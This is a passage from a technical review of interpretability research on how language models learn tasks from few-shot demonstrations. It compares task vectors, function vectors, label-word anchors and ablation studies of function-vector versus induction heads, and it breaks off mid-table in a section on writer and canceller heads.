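The model mostly followed the vector. This is good evidence that, after layer L, the state at the final arrow affects the output more than anything the later layers can still get from the demonstrations. But the test covered only three pairs of tasks, and on two of them accuracy on B was noticeably below 80%. The demonstrations may have caused part of that shortfall, although task vectors also lose some accuracy when the demonstrations don't conflict with them.

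The experiment also does not show what kind of information the vector contains. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration that combines the original ones, which would be less abstract than a rule.

### How task vectors differ from function vectors

Hendel and colleagues take the whole residual stream state at one token position, whereas Todd and colleagues sum only the outputs of attention heads selected for their causal effect. Using the whole state requires no search over heads and includes feed-forward outputs, which function vectors leave out. It also includes everything else at that position, such as the identity of the separator token and traces of the dummy query. Researchers typically average task vectors over many prompts too, according to *Scaling sparse feature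 circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). Averaging reduces the traces of the dummy query but not those of the separator.

Some evidence suggests that the extra content makes task vectors less effective. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* describes rewriting task vectors as combinations of a few directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The simplified vectors worked better than the originals. However, the method adjusts the combination by gradient descent on the task, so the improvement could come from this optimization as well as from removing irrelevant content.

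The two methods also insert the vector differently. A task vector replaces the state at the final token, while a function vector is added to it. This difference probably explains much of an apparent contradiction between the two studies. When Todd and colleagues added an averaged whole state to GPT-J, the model reached 79.5% accuracy with shuffled labels but only 9.5% with no demonstrations. When Hendel and colleagues replaced the state, GPT-J reached 68% on antonyms and 72% on capitals with no demonstrations.

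Adding one whole state to another duplicates everything the two have in common, a problem that replacing the state avoids. The layer also matters, since adding the average state at layer 12 gave 24.3% on antonyms, well above the 9.5% average in the main comparison. The 9.5% is therefore a poor estimate of what a task vector can do. It supports selecting heads if the vector will be added, but it doesn't show that the whole state represents the task poorly.

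An added vector must be large enough to affect the state. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, could not get function vectors to work on Google's Gemma 3 models, although task vectors worked. They suspect the residual stream in these models grows so large that the added vector would need scaling up.

A task vector comes from one layer and is put back in at the same layer, while a function vector sums the outputs of heads from several layers and is usually added at a single layer. Saglam, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, argue that this sum is partly redundant because the state at any layer already includes the outputs of earlier heads. They instead build a separate vector for each layer by summing that layer's head outputs with learned weights.

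*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), by Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, compares the two kinds of vector on newer models. Each method used eight demonstrations to extract a vector and another 32 examples to tune its settings. The table shows each method's accuracy on queries with no demonstrations, alongside ordinary eight-shot accuracy.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, task vector | Qwen3-8B, function vector | Qwen3-8B, eight-shot | Llama 3.1 8B, task vector | Llama 3.1 8B, function vector | Llama 3.1 8B, eight-shot |
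|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49% | 37% | 69% | 53% | 64% | 71% |
| Uppercase | 95% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 51% | 100% |
| Reverse | 9% | 21% | 67% | 6% | 6% | 48% |
| Deduplicate | 9% | 57% | 77% | 2% | 2% | 38% |

Neither task vectors nor function vectors are consistently better, and which scores higher can change with the model. On translation in Qwen3-4B, the task vector scored 44% and the function vector 0%. The largest gap in the table, on deduplication in Qwen3-8B, persisted across ten random samples of demonstrations, with the function vector averaging 56% and the task vector 7%. On reversal, both vectors score far below eight-shot accuracy.

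### Task vectors made of weights

"Task vector" also has an older meaning. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

τ_t = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, not for a state in the residual stream. Adding τ_t, scaled by a factor λ, to the original weights gives a model with weights θ_pre + λτ_t. Subtracting τ_t can weaken a behaviour. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

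A weight-space task vector requires training and has one number per weight, or about 6 billion in GPT-J. An activation-space task vector comes from running the model on a prompt, doesn't change the weights, and has only 4,096 numbers in GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name "task vector" because the motivation was similar, but their experiments don't show that the two kinds of vector have the same effect inside a model.

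### When a usable task vector exists

Few-shot accuracy usually rises with more demonstrations, so a model might build up a representation of the task as it processes the prompt and keep it until the answer. Because each position has its own residual stream, the model would need copies at many positions. Li and colleagues tested whether such copies exist in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

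Their prompts alternate lines such as "Q: true" and "A: false". They extracted the state at each of five format tokens: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A", and the colon before the answer. They patched each state into the same token of a prompt with no demonstrations, and searched for the best layer for each token separately. They also trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the same states. The main results cover 14 tasks with short answers.

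Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all five tokens. But for most tasks, only the state at the colon before the answer could make the model perform the task in a new prompt. Accuracy with states from the other tokens was close to zero. So the information that distinguishes antonyms from translation is present throughout the prompt, while a state that can induce either task appears just before each answer and is absent at the next "Q".

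Vocabulary could explain some of the classifiers' success, since country names identify a country-capital prompt. Li and colleagues repeated the test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. A classifier's success shows that the information is available but doesn't establish that the model uses it.

Patching at the other tokens could have failed because of their position, even if the patched states contained the task. A state patched in at "Q", for example, can affect the answer only if later positions attend to it. To test this, Li and colleagues took states that induced the task at the final colon and patched them in at other tokens. In the Qwen3 models, this induced the task at several of those tokens, which suggests that the usual states there lack something in those models. The separation between tokens is also incomplete, since states from the colon after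 "Q" partly restored some tasks when patched in at the final colon.

The usable state is not always present, but it improves with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues extracted task vectors after 0 to 32 examples. On 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in step with few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and the fruits in a list of three words. Gemma 3 got better at both tasks with more examples, but vectors from 32-example prompts recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. In the Gemma models, vectors from different prompts also tended to become shorter and more alike with more examples. In some Qwen3 models they became longer and more varied, so convergence does not generally explain why vectors taken after more examples work better.

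The effect of a single patch often fades over longer answers, most clearly when the prompt demonstrates several tasks at once. For example, if each answer is an antonym followed by the company that makes a product, the vector from the colon induces the antonym but not the company. Patching states from the comma before the second answer into the matching comma restored the next output in 20 to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when the states came from the colon.

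All these tests patch one token at one layer, so they could miss a task representation spread over several tokens or layers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The counting tasks may have such a representation. Function vectors combine several layers and showed the same dependence on position and the same fading in the Qwen3 models, but they too come from a single token.

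## How demonstrations are gathered: label words and the sum over examples

Function vectors and task vectors both come from the final token of the prompt. The demonstrations sit at earlier positions, so attention has to carry information about them forward. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed a route for classification prompts, in which every demonstration ends with one of a few fixed labels. In "Review: a dull film. Sentiment: Negative", the word "Negative" comes last, so its position can attend to the whole demonstration. They put forward two hypotheses:

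- In shallow layers, each label word gathers information from the demonstrations.
- In deep layers, the final position reads the prediction from the label words.

The term "anchors" for label words comes from *Label Words are Anchors*, which tested the idea on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J. The four datasets cover film-review sentiment (two labels), question types (six), news topics (four) and emotions (four). Most prompts had one demonstration per label.

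### Tracing and blocking the flow

The first evidence is a saliency score for each layer:

I_ℓ = |Σ_h A_{hℓ} ⊙ ∂L/∂A_{hℓ}|

A_{hℓ} is the matrix of attention weights for head h in layer ℓ, L is the loss on the correct label, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The score for positions i and j estimates how much the loss depends on attention from i to j. In shallow layers, attention from label words to the text before them scored high. In deep layers, attention from the final position to the label words scored highest. Both kinds of attention usually scored above the average for all other pairs of positions.

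A gradient only estimates the effect of a small change, so Wang and colleagues also blocked attention directly by setting the weights from each label word to all earlier positions to zero, in either the first five layers or the last five. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most probable words overlapped with the original five. Blocking the first five layers changed the predictions much more than blocking the last five or blocking attention from randomly chosen non-label words. This supports the first hypothesis, although a blocked label word loses access to the formatting ("Sentiment:") as well as the review, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

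For the second hypothesis, they treated the final position's attention to each label word as a score for that label and checked how well the scores predicted the model's output. They measured this with AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and it came close to 0.8 in deep layers. The correlation is clear, but earlier layers might already have determined the answer, and the attention scores might only reflect it.

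Changing the attention gives a better test. Wang and colleagues multiplied the final position's attention to label word i by exp(β_i), with a separate β_i for each head and layer, and trained the β_i values on four extra examples per label. The table shows GPT2-XL's accuracy.

| Method | Sentiment | Question type | News topic | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per label | 61.3% | 57.6% | 73.3% | 15.4% | 51.9% |
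| Five per label (three for news) | 64.8% | 60.4% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 46.9% |
| One per label, re-weighted | 90.1% | 60.9% | 81.9% | 41.6% | 68.6% |

Adjusting attention to label words evidently steers the prediction effectively, but it is less clear how much the gain tells us about the model's normal processing. On the emotions task, the unmodified model scored below the 25% expected from uniform guessing, so it must have heavily favoured the wrong labels. Training β could correct such a bias without improving how the model uses the demonstrations.

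Wang and colleagues also compressed the demonstrations by keeping only the hidden states of the label words and the formatting, at every layer, and placing these before the query. GPT-J then reached 55.6% accuracy, compared with 56.8% with the full demonstrations, and ran 1.5 to 2.9 times as fast. Supplying the same words as plain text gave only 40.8%, so their hidden states must contain information gathered from elsewhere. Other words gather information too, since replacing the label words' states with those of the best of 20 random sets of non-label words gave 52.3%. The gap was wider in how often the model's original predictions were preserved, at 89% with the label words and 71% with the non-label words. Compression reduced GPT2-XL's accuracy more, from 51.9% to 45.0%.

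Label states without the formatting were not enough in either case, because the model then favoured common words such as "the".

### When every demonstration has a different output

In sentiment classification, the right answer already appears in the prompt as a label. The model can find it by attending to the labels of similar reviews and copying them. According to *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024), the model encodes each input, merges the encoding into the label token, and retrieves the labels whose inputs resemble the query.

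Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out a detailed version for two-class prompts in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The labels were often invented words such as "foo" and "bar", which have no prior connection to the classes. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the correct label's lead in log-probability fell by 2.87 nats, and the key vectors at the label tokens accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the lead by only 0.08 nats.

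So the class stored at a label token helps determine whether the final position attends there, and the label's identity determines what that position copies. This makes the anchor hypothesis more precise. Gao and Gao's account also corrects its timing, placing the heads that write the class into the label tokens in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 23, rather than the first few.

Copying a label can't solve the antonym prompt, because the answer, "slow", never appears in it. The first hypothesis could still hold, because the position of "cold" can gather the information that "cold" is the opposite of "hot". The second hypothesis has to change so that the final position takes the relation from the outputs and something then applies it to "fast". Wang and colleagues tested only classification, so their results don't establish this account of the antonym prompt.

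### Links between demonstrations

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested the broader version on Gemma-2 2B. The five tasks were copying a word, capitalizing a word, naming a country's capital, giving a verb's past tense, and naming an athlete's sport.

To stop position A from passing information directly to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B received from A, in every layer and head, with those from a prompt of random words. They kept the separators the same so the model could still recognize the format.

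The simplest circuit Bakalova and colleagues tried corresponds to the label-word picture. It keeps the links from each input to its own output, from each output to the final separator, and from the query to the final separator. They call it the parallel circuit because each demonstration contributes separately. They then looked for a small set of links between demonstrations that would restore most of the accuracy this circuit loses. The table gives results with ten demonstrations.

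| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With links between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-past | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Country-capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Person-sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The parallel circuit was enough for copying, with 96% accuracy against 100% for the full model. The large losses on capitals and capitalization show that processing label words separately is not always enough. The effect of scale varied by task. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the parallel circuit reached 80% on capitals, close to the full model's 89%, but only 34% on capitalization, where the full model scored 100%.

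To find out what the links carry, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information on one kind of link at a time. On the links from the outputs to the final separator, information from other valid demonstrations worked as well as the original. Information from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, made the model fail at four of the five tasks. The outputs therefore pass on the relation, as the extended label-word account requires. The exception was person-sport, which kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, it was enough that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports.

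The links between demonstrations mostly carry information about the type of input or output, and sometimes about the task itself. In the capitals task, for example, changing the information one output received from the previous output hurt performance only when the replacement was not a capital city.

The same experiments count against retrieval by similarity on these tasks. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys at the outputs, or the query vector at the final separator, with vectors from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, so retrieving the demonstrations most similar to the query at the final separator wasn't necessary. Gao and Gao's heads do match the query's class, which may be because the tasks differ. A similar review is good evidence about a sentiment label, but France's similarity to Spain doesn't help to produce "Madrid".

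Links between demonstrations matter more when some are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so the pair "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model scored 95%, but the parallel circuit fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Adding links between neighbouring demonstrations raised the circuit's score to 68%, and a larger set of links that included the separators raised it to 90%.

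Bakalova and colleagues found that the ambiguous pairs do not pick up the right task from the clear ones. They took the 90% circuit and replaced what the final separator received from the ambiguous pairs with information from prompts in which every pair was ambiguous, and accuracy stayed at 90%. Then they replaced what it received from the clear pairs with information from prompts in which every pair was clear, and accuracy fell to 46%. A pair like "make → made" evidently has a different representation when the prompt also contains ambiguous pairs, and the model needs that difference to get the task right.

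### A function vector as a weighted sum

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* takes the same question to the function vector itself. The study covers six Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the figures here are for Gemma-2-2B unless stated otherwise. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts, which hides what any one demonstration contributes. The 2026 study computes a vector for each prompt p by summing the outputs of the function vector heads at its final token:

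v(p) = Σ_{a ∈ A} a(p)

To isolate demonstration i, the researchers ran the prompt again with a mask that let the final token attend only to that demonstration and the query. The same heads then gave a smaller-scale function vector, v_i(p). They fitted the full vector as a weighted sum of these:

v(p) ≈ Σ_i w_i v_i(p)

The weights w_i were the same for a whole batch of prompts, so w_2 measures the usual contribution of whichever demonstration comes second.

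With three to ten demonstrations, the average cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding the fitted vector to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy achieved with the actual vector. These results agree with Dong and colleagues' conjecture that a task vector combines the demonstrations linearly, although their conjecture concerns the whole residual stream.

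The fit could have been poor even though an attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum over positions. The attention weights depend on everything the head can attend to, so they could have changed in complicated ways when the mask left only one demonstration. In a control experiment that used v_i from the wrong prompts, the fit often still explained 70 to 80% of the variance. Most of the fit therefore reflects what the vectors have in common across prompts, and a smaller part depends on the particular demonstrations.

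The next table shows the fitted weights for five demonstrations. In the "isolated" rows, the demonstrations could not attend to each other or to the query. In the ambiguous prompts, only the second and fourth verbs were clear.

| Task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-capital, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country-capital, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
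| Ambiguous past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Isolated demonstrations have more weight the later they come. In the intact model, this recency effect disappears, and the clear verbs dominate in the ambiguous prompts. The fourth position is better evidence of this dominance than the second, which also has the largest weight on the capitals task, where no demonstration is ambiguous.

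Attention from the function vector heads shows a similar change. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the attention on demonstrations when the demonstrations were isolated from each other, and 61% in the intact model. Even attention would have given them 30%, so nearly all of the preference in this case came from links between demonstrations.

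As the number of unambiguous demonstrations grows, those links spread attention more evenly. On the capitals task with ten demonstrations, they moved the average attended position from 5.98 to 5.44, where an even spread would give 5.5. With three demonstrations, they hardly moved it (from 2.18 to 2.16). The weighted sum also holds for longer prompts, though less exactly. With 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma-2 models, it explained 69 to 84% of the variance in the intact models, and the fitted vector was 82 to 112% as accurate as the original.

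Links between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they collect there. To separate these effects, the researchers combined queries and keys from an intact run with values from an isolated run, and vice versa. They repeated this for every combination of model, task, prompt length and arrangement. On ambiguous tasks, intact queries and keys improved the vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations, while intact values did so in only 56. The links therefore help mainly by directing attention better. This is compatible with the finding that swapping keys between prompts did no harm, because the keys in that experiment came from equally informative demonstrations.

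On ordinary tasks, neither change reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Bakalova and colleagues saw large losses on capitals and capitalization, but the two studies measure different things. The decomposition scores a function vector by adding it to a new prompt, so the score omits anything the demonstrations contribute at the query's position. Bakalova and colleagues found that on capitals, some information about the input type reaches the answer this way, moving from the last demonstration's input to the query and then to the final separator.

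## Function vector heads against token induction heads: the ablation evidence

Function vector (FV) heads and token induction heads both attend from the end of a few-shot prompt to the outputs of the demonstrations, and some heads in GPT-J behave as both. Finding out which kind few-shot learning depends on requires removing one kind while keeping the other. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on FV heads, especially in the larger models.

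### Two scores for every head

The induction score puts a number on prefix matching. For 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀, repeated as r′₁ … r′₅₀, it adds up the attention from each repeated token to the one that followed its first occurrence:

S_I = Σ_i A(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this attention over 1,000 sequences and normalized it by total attention, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Because the score measures only attention, a head can score high without copying anything.

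The FV score is Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect. To avoid scoring and testing heads on the same tasks, Yin and Steinhardt split 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks into 26 for computing the score and 11 for measuring few-shot accuracy. They also tested on four variations of existing tasks and four binding tasks, which require the model to track which items in the prompt belong together.

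In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score have no head in common. In the other five, the overlap is 5 to 15%, which is one to three heads out of about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads. Zero overlap is weaker evidence that the two kinds are distinct in the four models with fewer than 150 heads, where the top 2% contains three heads at most. Induction heads are mostly in early-middle layers, and FV heads are slightly deeper.

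FV scores and induction scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high by FV score. Many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training.

### Removing the heads

Yin and Steinhardt removed either FV heads or induction heads, amounting to between 1 and 20% of a model's heads, by replacing each head's output with its average over the few-shot tasks. Removing either kind lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing FV heads lowered it more than removing induction heads, and this difference was larger in larger models. The difference shrank as more heads were removed, but the two sets also had more heads in common.

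Yin and Steinhardt introduced ablation with exclusion to separate induction heads from FV heads. When they ablate induction heads, they skip any head in the top 2% by FV score and take the next one in the induction ranking instead, so the total stays the same. When they ablate FV heads, they skip the top 2% by induction score in the same way. In a model with 1,000 heads, a 5% ablation of induction heads still removes 50 heads, but none of the 20 with the highest FV scores.

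With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

Token-loss difference gave a different result. In the smallest models, removing induction heads or FV heads had about the same effect as removing random heads. In models above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, although this gap narrowed as models got larger.

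Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison on three newer models, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first is a standard transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 during training as the researchers duplicated layers. The third runs one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. The basic pattern therefore isn't specific to the older models, though the researchers trained each model only once.

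Whether these results show that FV heads drive few-shot learning depends on what the scores measure, whether exclusion is a fair control, which measure of in-context learning is right, whether the selection method favours FV heads, and whether the trend with model size continues.

### Do the scores identify mechanisms?

A high induction score shows how a head attends on repeated random tokens, but the head may behave differently in a few-shot prompt. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found that the score can rise without clear benefit to few-shot learning. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on natural text, with or without short snippets in which a span of 20 random tokens appears twice. The snippets reliably strengthened induction heads, but average few-shot scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed (24.3 against 24.2 for the best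 1-billion-parameter variant). On tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text. In the other models, extra training on copying had apparently spread induction over more heads, so performance depended less on the strongest ones. A head's induction score is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's performance depends on it.

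The FV score measures a causal effect, so it is more closely tied to the task, but it doesn't show how a head produces that effect. Some of the heads it selects may perform a more abstract kind of induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.82 between heads that produce function vectors and symbolic induction heads, which continue patterns such as A-B-A over arbitrary tokens. The score can also miss heads that write a function. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition in which every answer is one too high, and found that none of the heads writing "+1" into the residual stream were FV heads.

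Despite these objections, the ablation result can still support a narrow claim. In these models, heads with high FV scores matter for few-shot accuracy, while heads with high induction scores matter much less if the strongest FV heads are left intact. This doesn't show that induction in the broader sense, matching an earlier situation and reusing what followed, is unimportant. Yin and Steinhardt call it speculation that FV heads perform more abstract computations than induction heads.

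### Is exclusion a fair control?

Removing a head that both copies tokens and encodes the task disrupts both functions, so an ablation can't show which one mattered. Exclusion avoids this problem by leaving in place the heads that rank at the top by both scores, whether the ablation targets function vector heads or induction heads. This treats the two kinds alike but gives no information about the heads that do both.

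The 2% cutoff also excludes many heads with intermediate induction scores. An FV head at the 93rd percentile by induction score, for example, counts as a non-induction head. Some of the harm from removing FV heads could therefore come from losing moderate induction behaviour. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because removing heads with even higher induction scores did little damage when the top FV heads remained.

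Compensation by other heads is harder to rule out. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads never eliminated a model's ability to do induction. The loss ranged from 3.6% of the measured gain in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium to 63.7% in the most affected model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, removing 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing the same number from the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%.

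So removing the strongest induction heads can have little effect even on induction. Yin and Steinhardt partly avoid this problem by removing up to 20% of heads, or about 200 in the same Pythia model, but that is fewer than half of the 443.

In their few-shot test, Kapl and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the tokens the model then generated, so the head still worked normally while the model processed the demonstrations. Their test would therefore miss an induction head that helps link demonstrations to each other or gather information at their outputs.

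### Large losses from removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

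In some of the tasks, the model must decide whether a short sequence of letters follows a pattern. In the repetition task, "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" and a random sequence ("Z E W F") is labeled "Bar". In other tasks, the model sees a pair of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and must identify the combination of categories. The table gives accuracy with 10 demonstrations, or 20 for the four-way task. In the "blocked" column, the heads stayed in place but could not use the attention pattern typical of induction.

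| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs (two-way) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs (four-way) | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 45.2% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
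| InternLM2-20B, word pairs (four-way) | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 37.4% | 73.1% |

Chance is about 50% on the two-way tasks, so removing about 30 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to detect repetition. Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none on ordinary classification datasets. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut this improvement by 63.8% when they were induction heads and by 11.8% when they were chosen at random. For film-review sentiment, removing induction heads pushed accuracy with ten demonstrations below accuracy with none. For hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

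Both studies measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice between that metric and token-loss difference can't explain why Crosbie and Shutova disagree with Yin and Steinhardt. Model size can't explain it either, since both of Crosbie and Shutova's models are larger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's 12. The remaining differences are in the design of the experiments.

| | Yin and Steinhardt | Crosbie and Shutova |
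|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 1–20% | 1% and 3% |
| Strongest FV heads | Spared in the main comparison | Not spared |
| Replacement output | Average over few-shot tasks | Average over ordinary sentences |
| Random control | Random heads | Random heads from the same layers |
| Tasks | 19, mostly from Todd and colleagues | Letter patterns, word pairs and classification |

Yin and Steinhardt attribute Crosbie and Shutova's earlier result to the removal of some induction heads that also carry task information. When Yin and Steinhardt did not exclude such heads, they too found that removing induction heads does more damage than removing random heads, so the two studies' measurements are compatible.

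The choice of tasks may matter just as much. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right answer is a label that already appears in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply it. To detect "X H X H", the model also has to match repeated letters, which is close to what defines an induction head. In tasks like antonyms and translation, the answer is usually a word that isn't in the prompt. Ablating induction heads on Crosbie and Shutova's tasks while sparing the top FV heads would show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

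The choice of replacement outputs may matter too. Crosbie and Shutova replace a head's output with its average over ordinary sentences, which also removes any signal that the text consists of input-output pairs. An average over few-shot prompts preserves that signal, so their ablation may do more harm.

Crosbie and Shutova regard the blocked column as evidence for induction specifically. They stopped tokens from attending to whatever had directly followed earlier tokens of the same kind, and this usually hurt performance about as much as removing the heads. But the last token before the answer is a colon, and the labels directly follow earlier colons, so the block also stops the final position from attending to the labels, where FV heads get much of their information. The experiment shows that these heads need to attend to the labels, but not whether they copy a label or infer the task.

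### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt use "in-context learning" to mean performing a task from demonstrations, which few-shot accuracy measures more directly than token-loss difference does. A researcher studying how models use long documents might reasonably prefer token-loss difference. The ablations show that results for one measure don't carry over to the other, and the two can even move in opposite directions during training. In all three of Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, few-shot performance improved while token-loss difference declined, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

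Token-loss difference can also fail to reflect damage. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.2 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference doesn't change, although the model has become worse at both. Kapl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed 9% of heads and measured the loss at each position in ordinary text. The increase in loss from removing FV heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing with position. In the standard model, removing FV heads still raised the loss more, even at late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. A small effect on token-loss difference therefore doesn't mean that FV heads are unimportant for predicting ordinary text.

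This finding also complicates the few-shot accuracy results. If removing FV heads makes a model generally worse at predicting text, some of the drop in few-shot accuracy may reflect that general damage rather than a lost ability to learn from demonstrations. Crosbie and Shutova reduce this problem by measuring improvement over zero-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt report ten-shot accuracy itself, so their main result could overstate how much FV heads contribute to few-shot learning specifically.

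### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

The FV score measures how much a head raises the probability of correct answers, and the ablations test whether removing high-scoring heads reduces the number of correct answers. The induction score measures how a head attends to random tokens. Even if both kinds of head were equally important, one would expect selecting heads by the causal FV score to identify those whose removal does more damage.

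Using separate tasks for scoring and testing answers part of this objection. The FV heads' advantage can't come from the particular tasks used to select them, and an effect that carries over to new tasks is evidence of a general role. But the test tasks are similar in kind to the scoring tasks, and four of them are variations. The comparison also still ranks FV heads by a causal score and induction heads by an attention score. Ranking induction heads by how much they help the model predict repeated text would make the comparison more even.

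Unlike the FV score, the induction score doesn't measure whether a head supports or opposes the right answer. A set of induction heads could therefore include both kinds, and removing them together might have little net effect.

### Writers and cancellers

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports opposed groups of this kind among heads that respond to the demonstrated task. The study covers Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has four demonstrations, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by a new pair of numbers. Each demonstration gives two numbers and a label determined by a hidden rule. In the hierarchical family of rules, the label might depend on whether the sum exceeds 7 or whether the two numbers are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

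The candidate heads in this study are mainly those whose direct contribution to the right label, relative to the wrong one, depends on the labels in the demonstrations. The study did not use the FV score to select them. To assign each head a role, it used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and transferred the head's contribution from one run to the other along its direct path to the output. A head is a writer if this moved the answer towards the right label by at least 5% of the full difference between the two runs, and a canceller if it moved the answer at least that far the other way. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each combination in which it appears.

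The next table shows the study's results from setting the heads' outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per combination. The last three columns give the change, in nats, in the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one.

| Rules and model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, no cancellers | Log-odds, no writers | Log-odds, no cancellers | Log-odds, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 61.4% | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
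| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 60.0% | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 65.4% | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 59.0% | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
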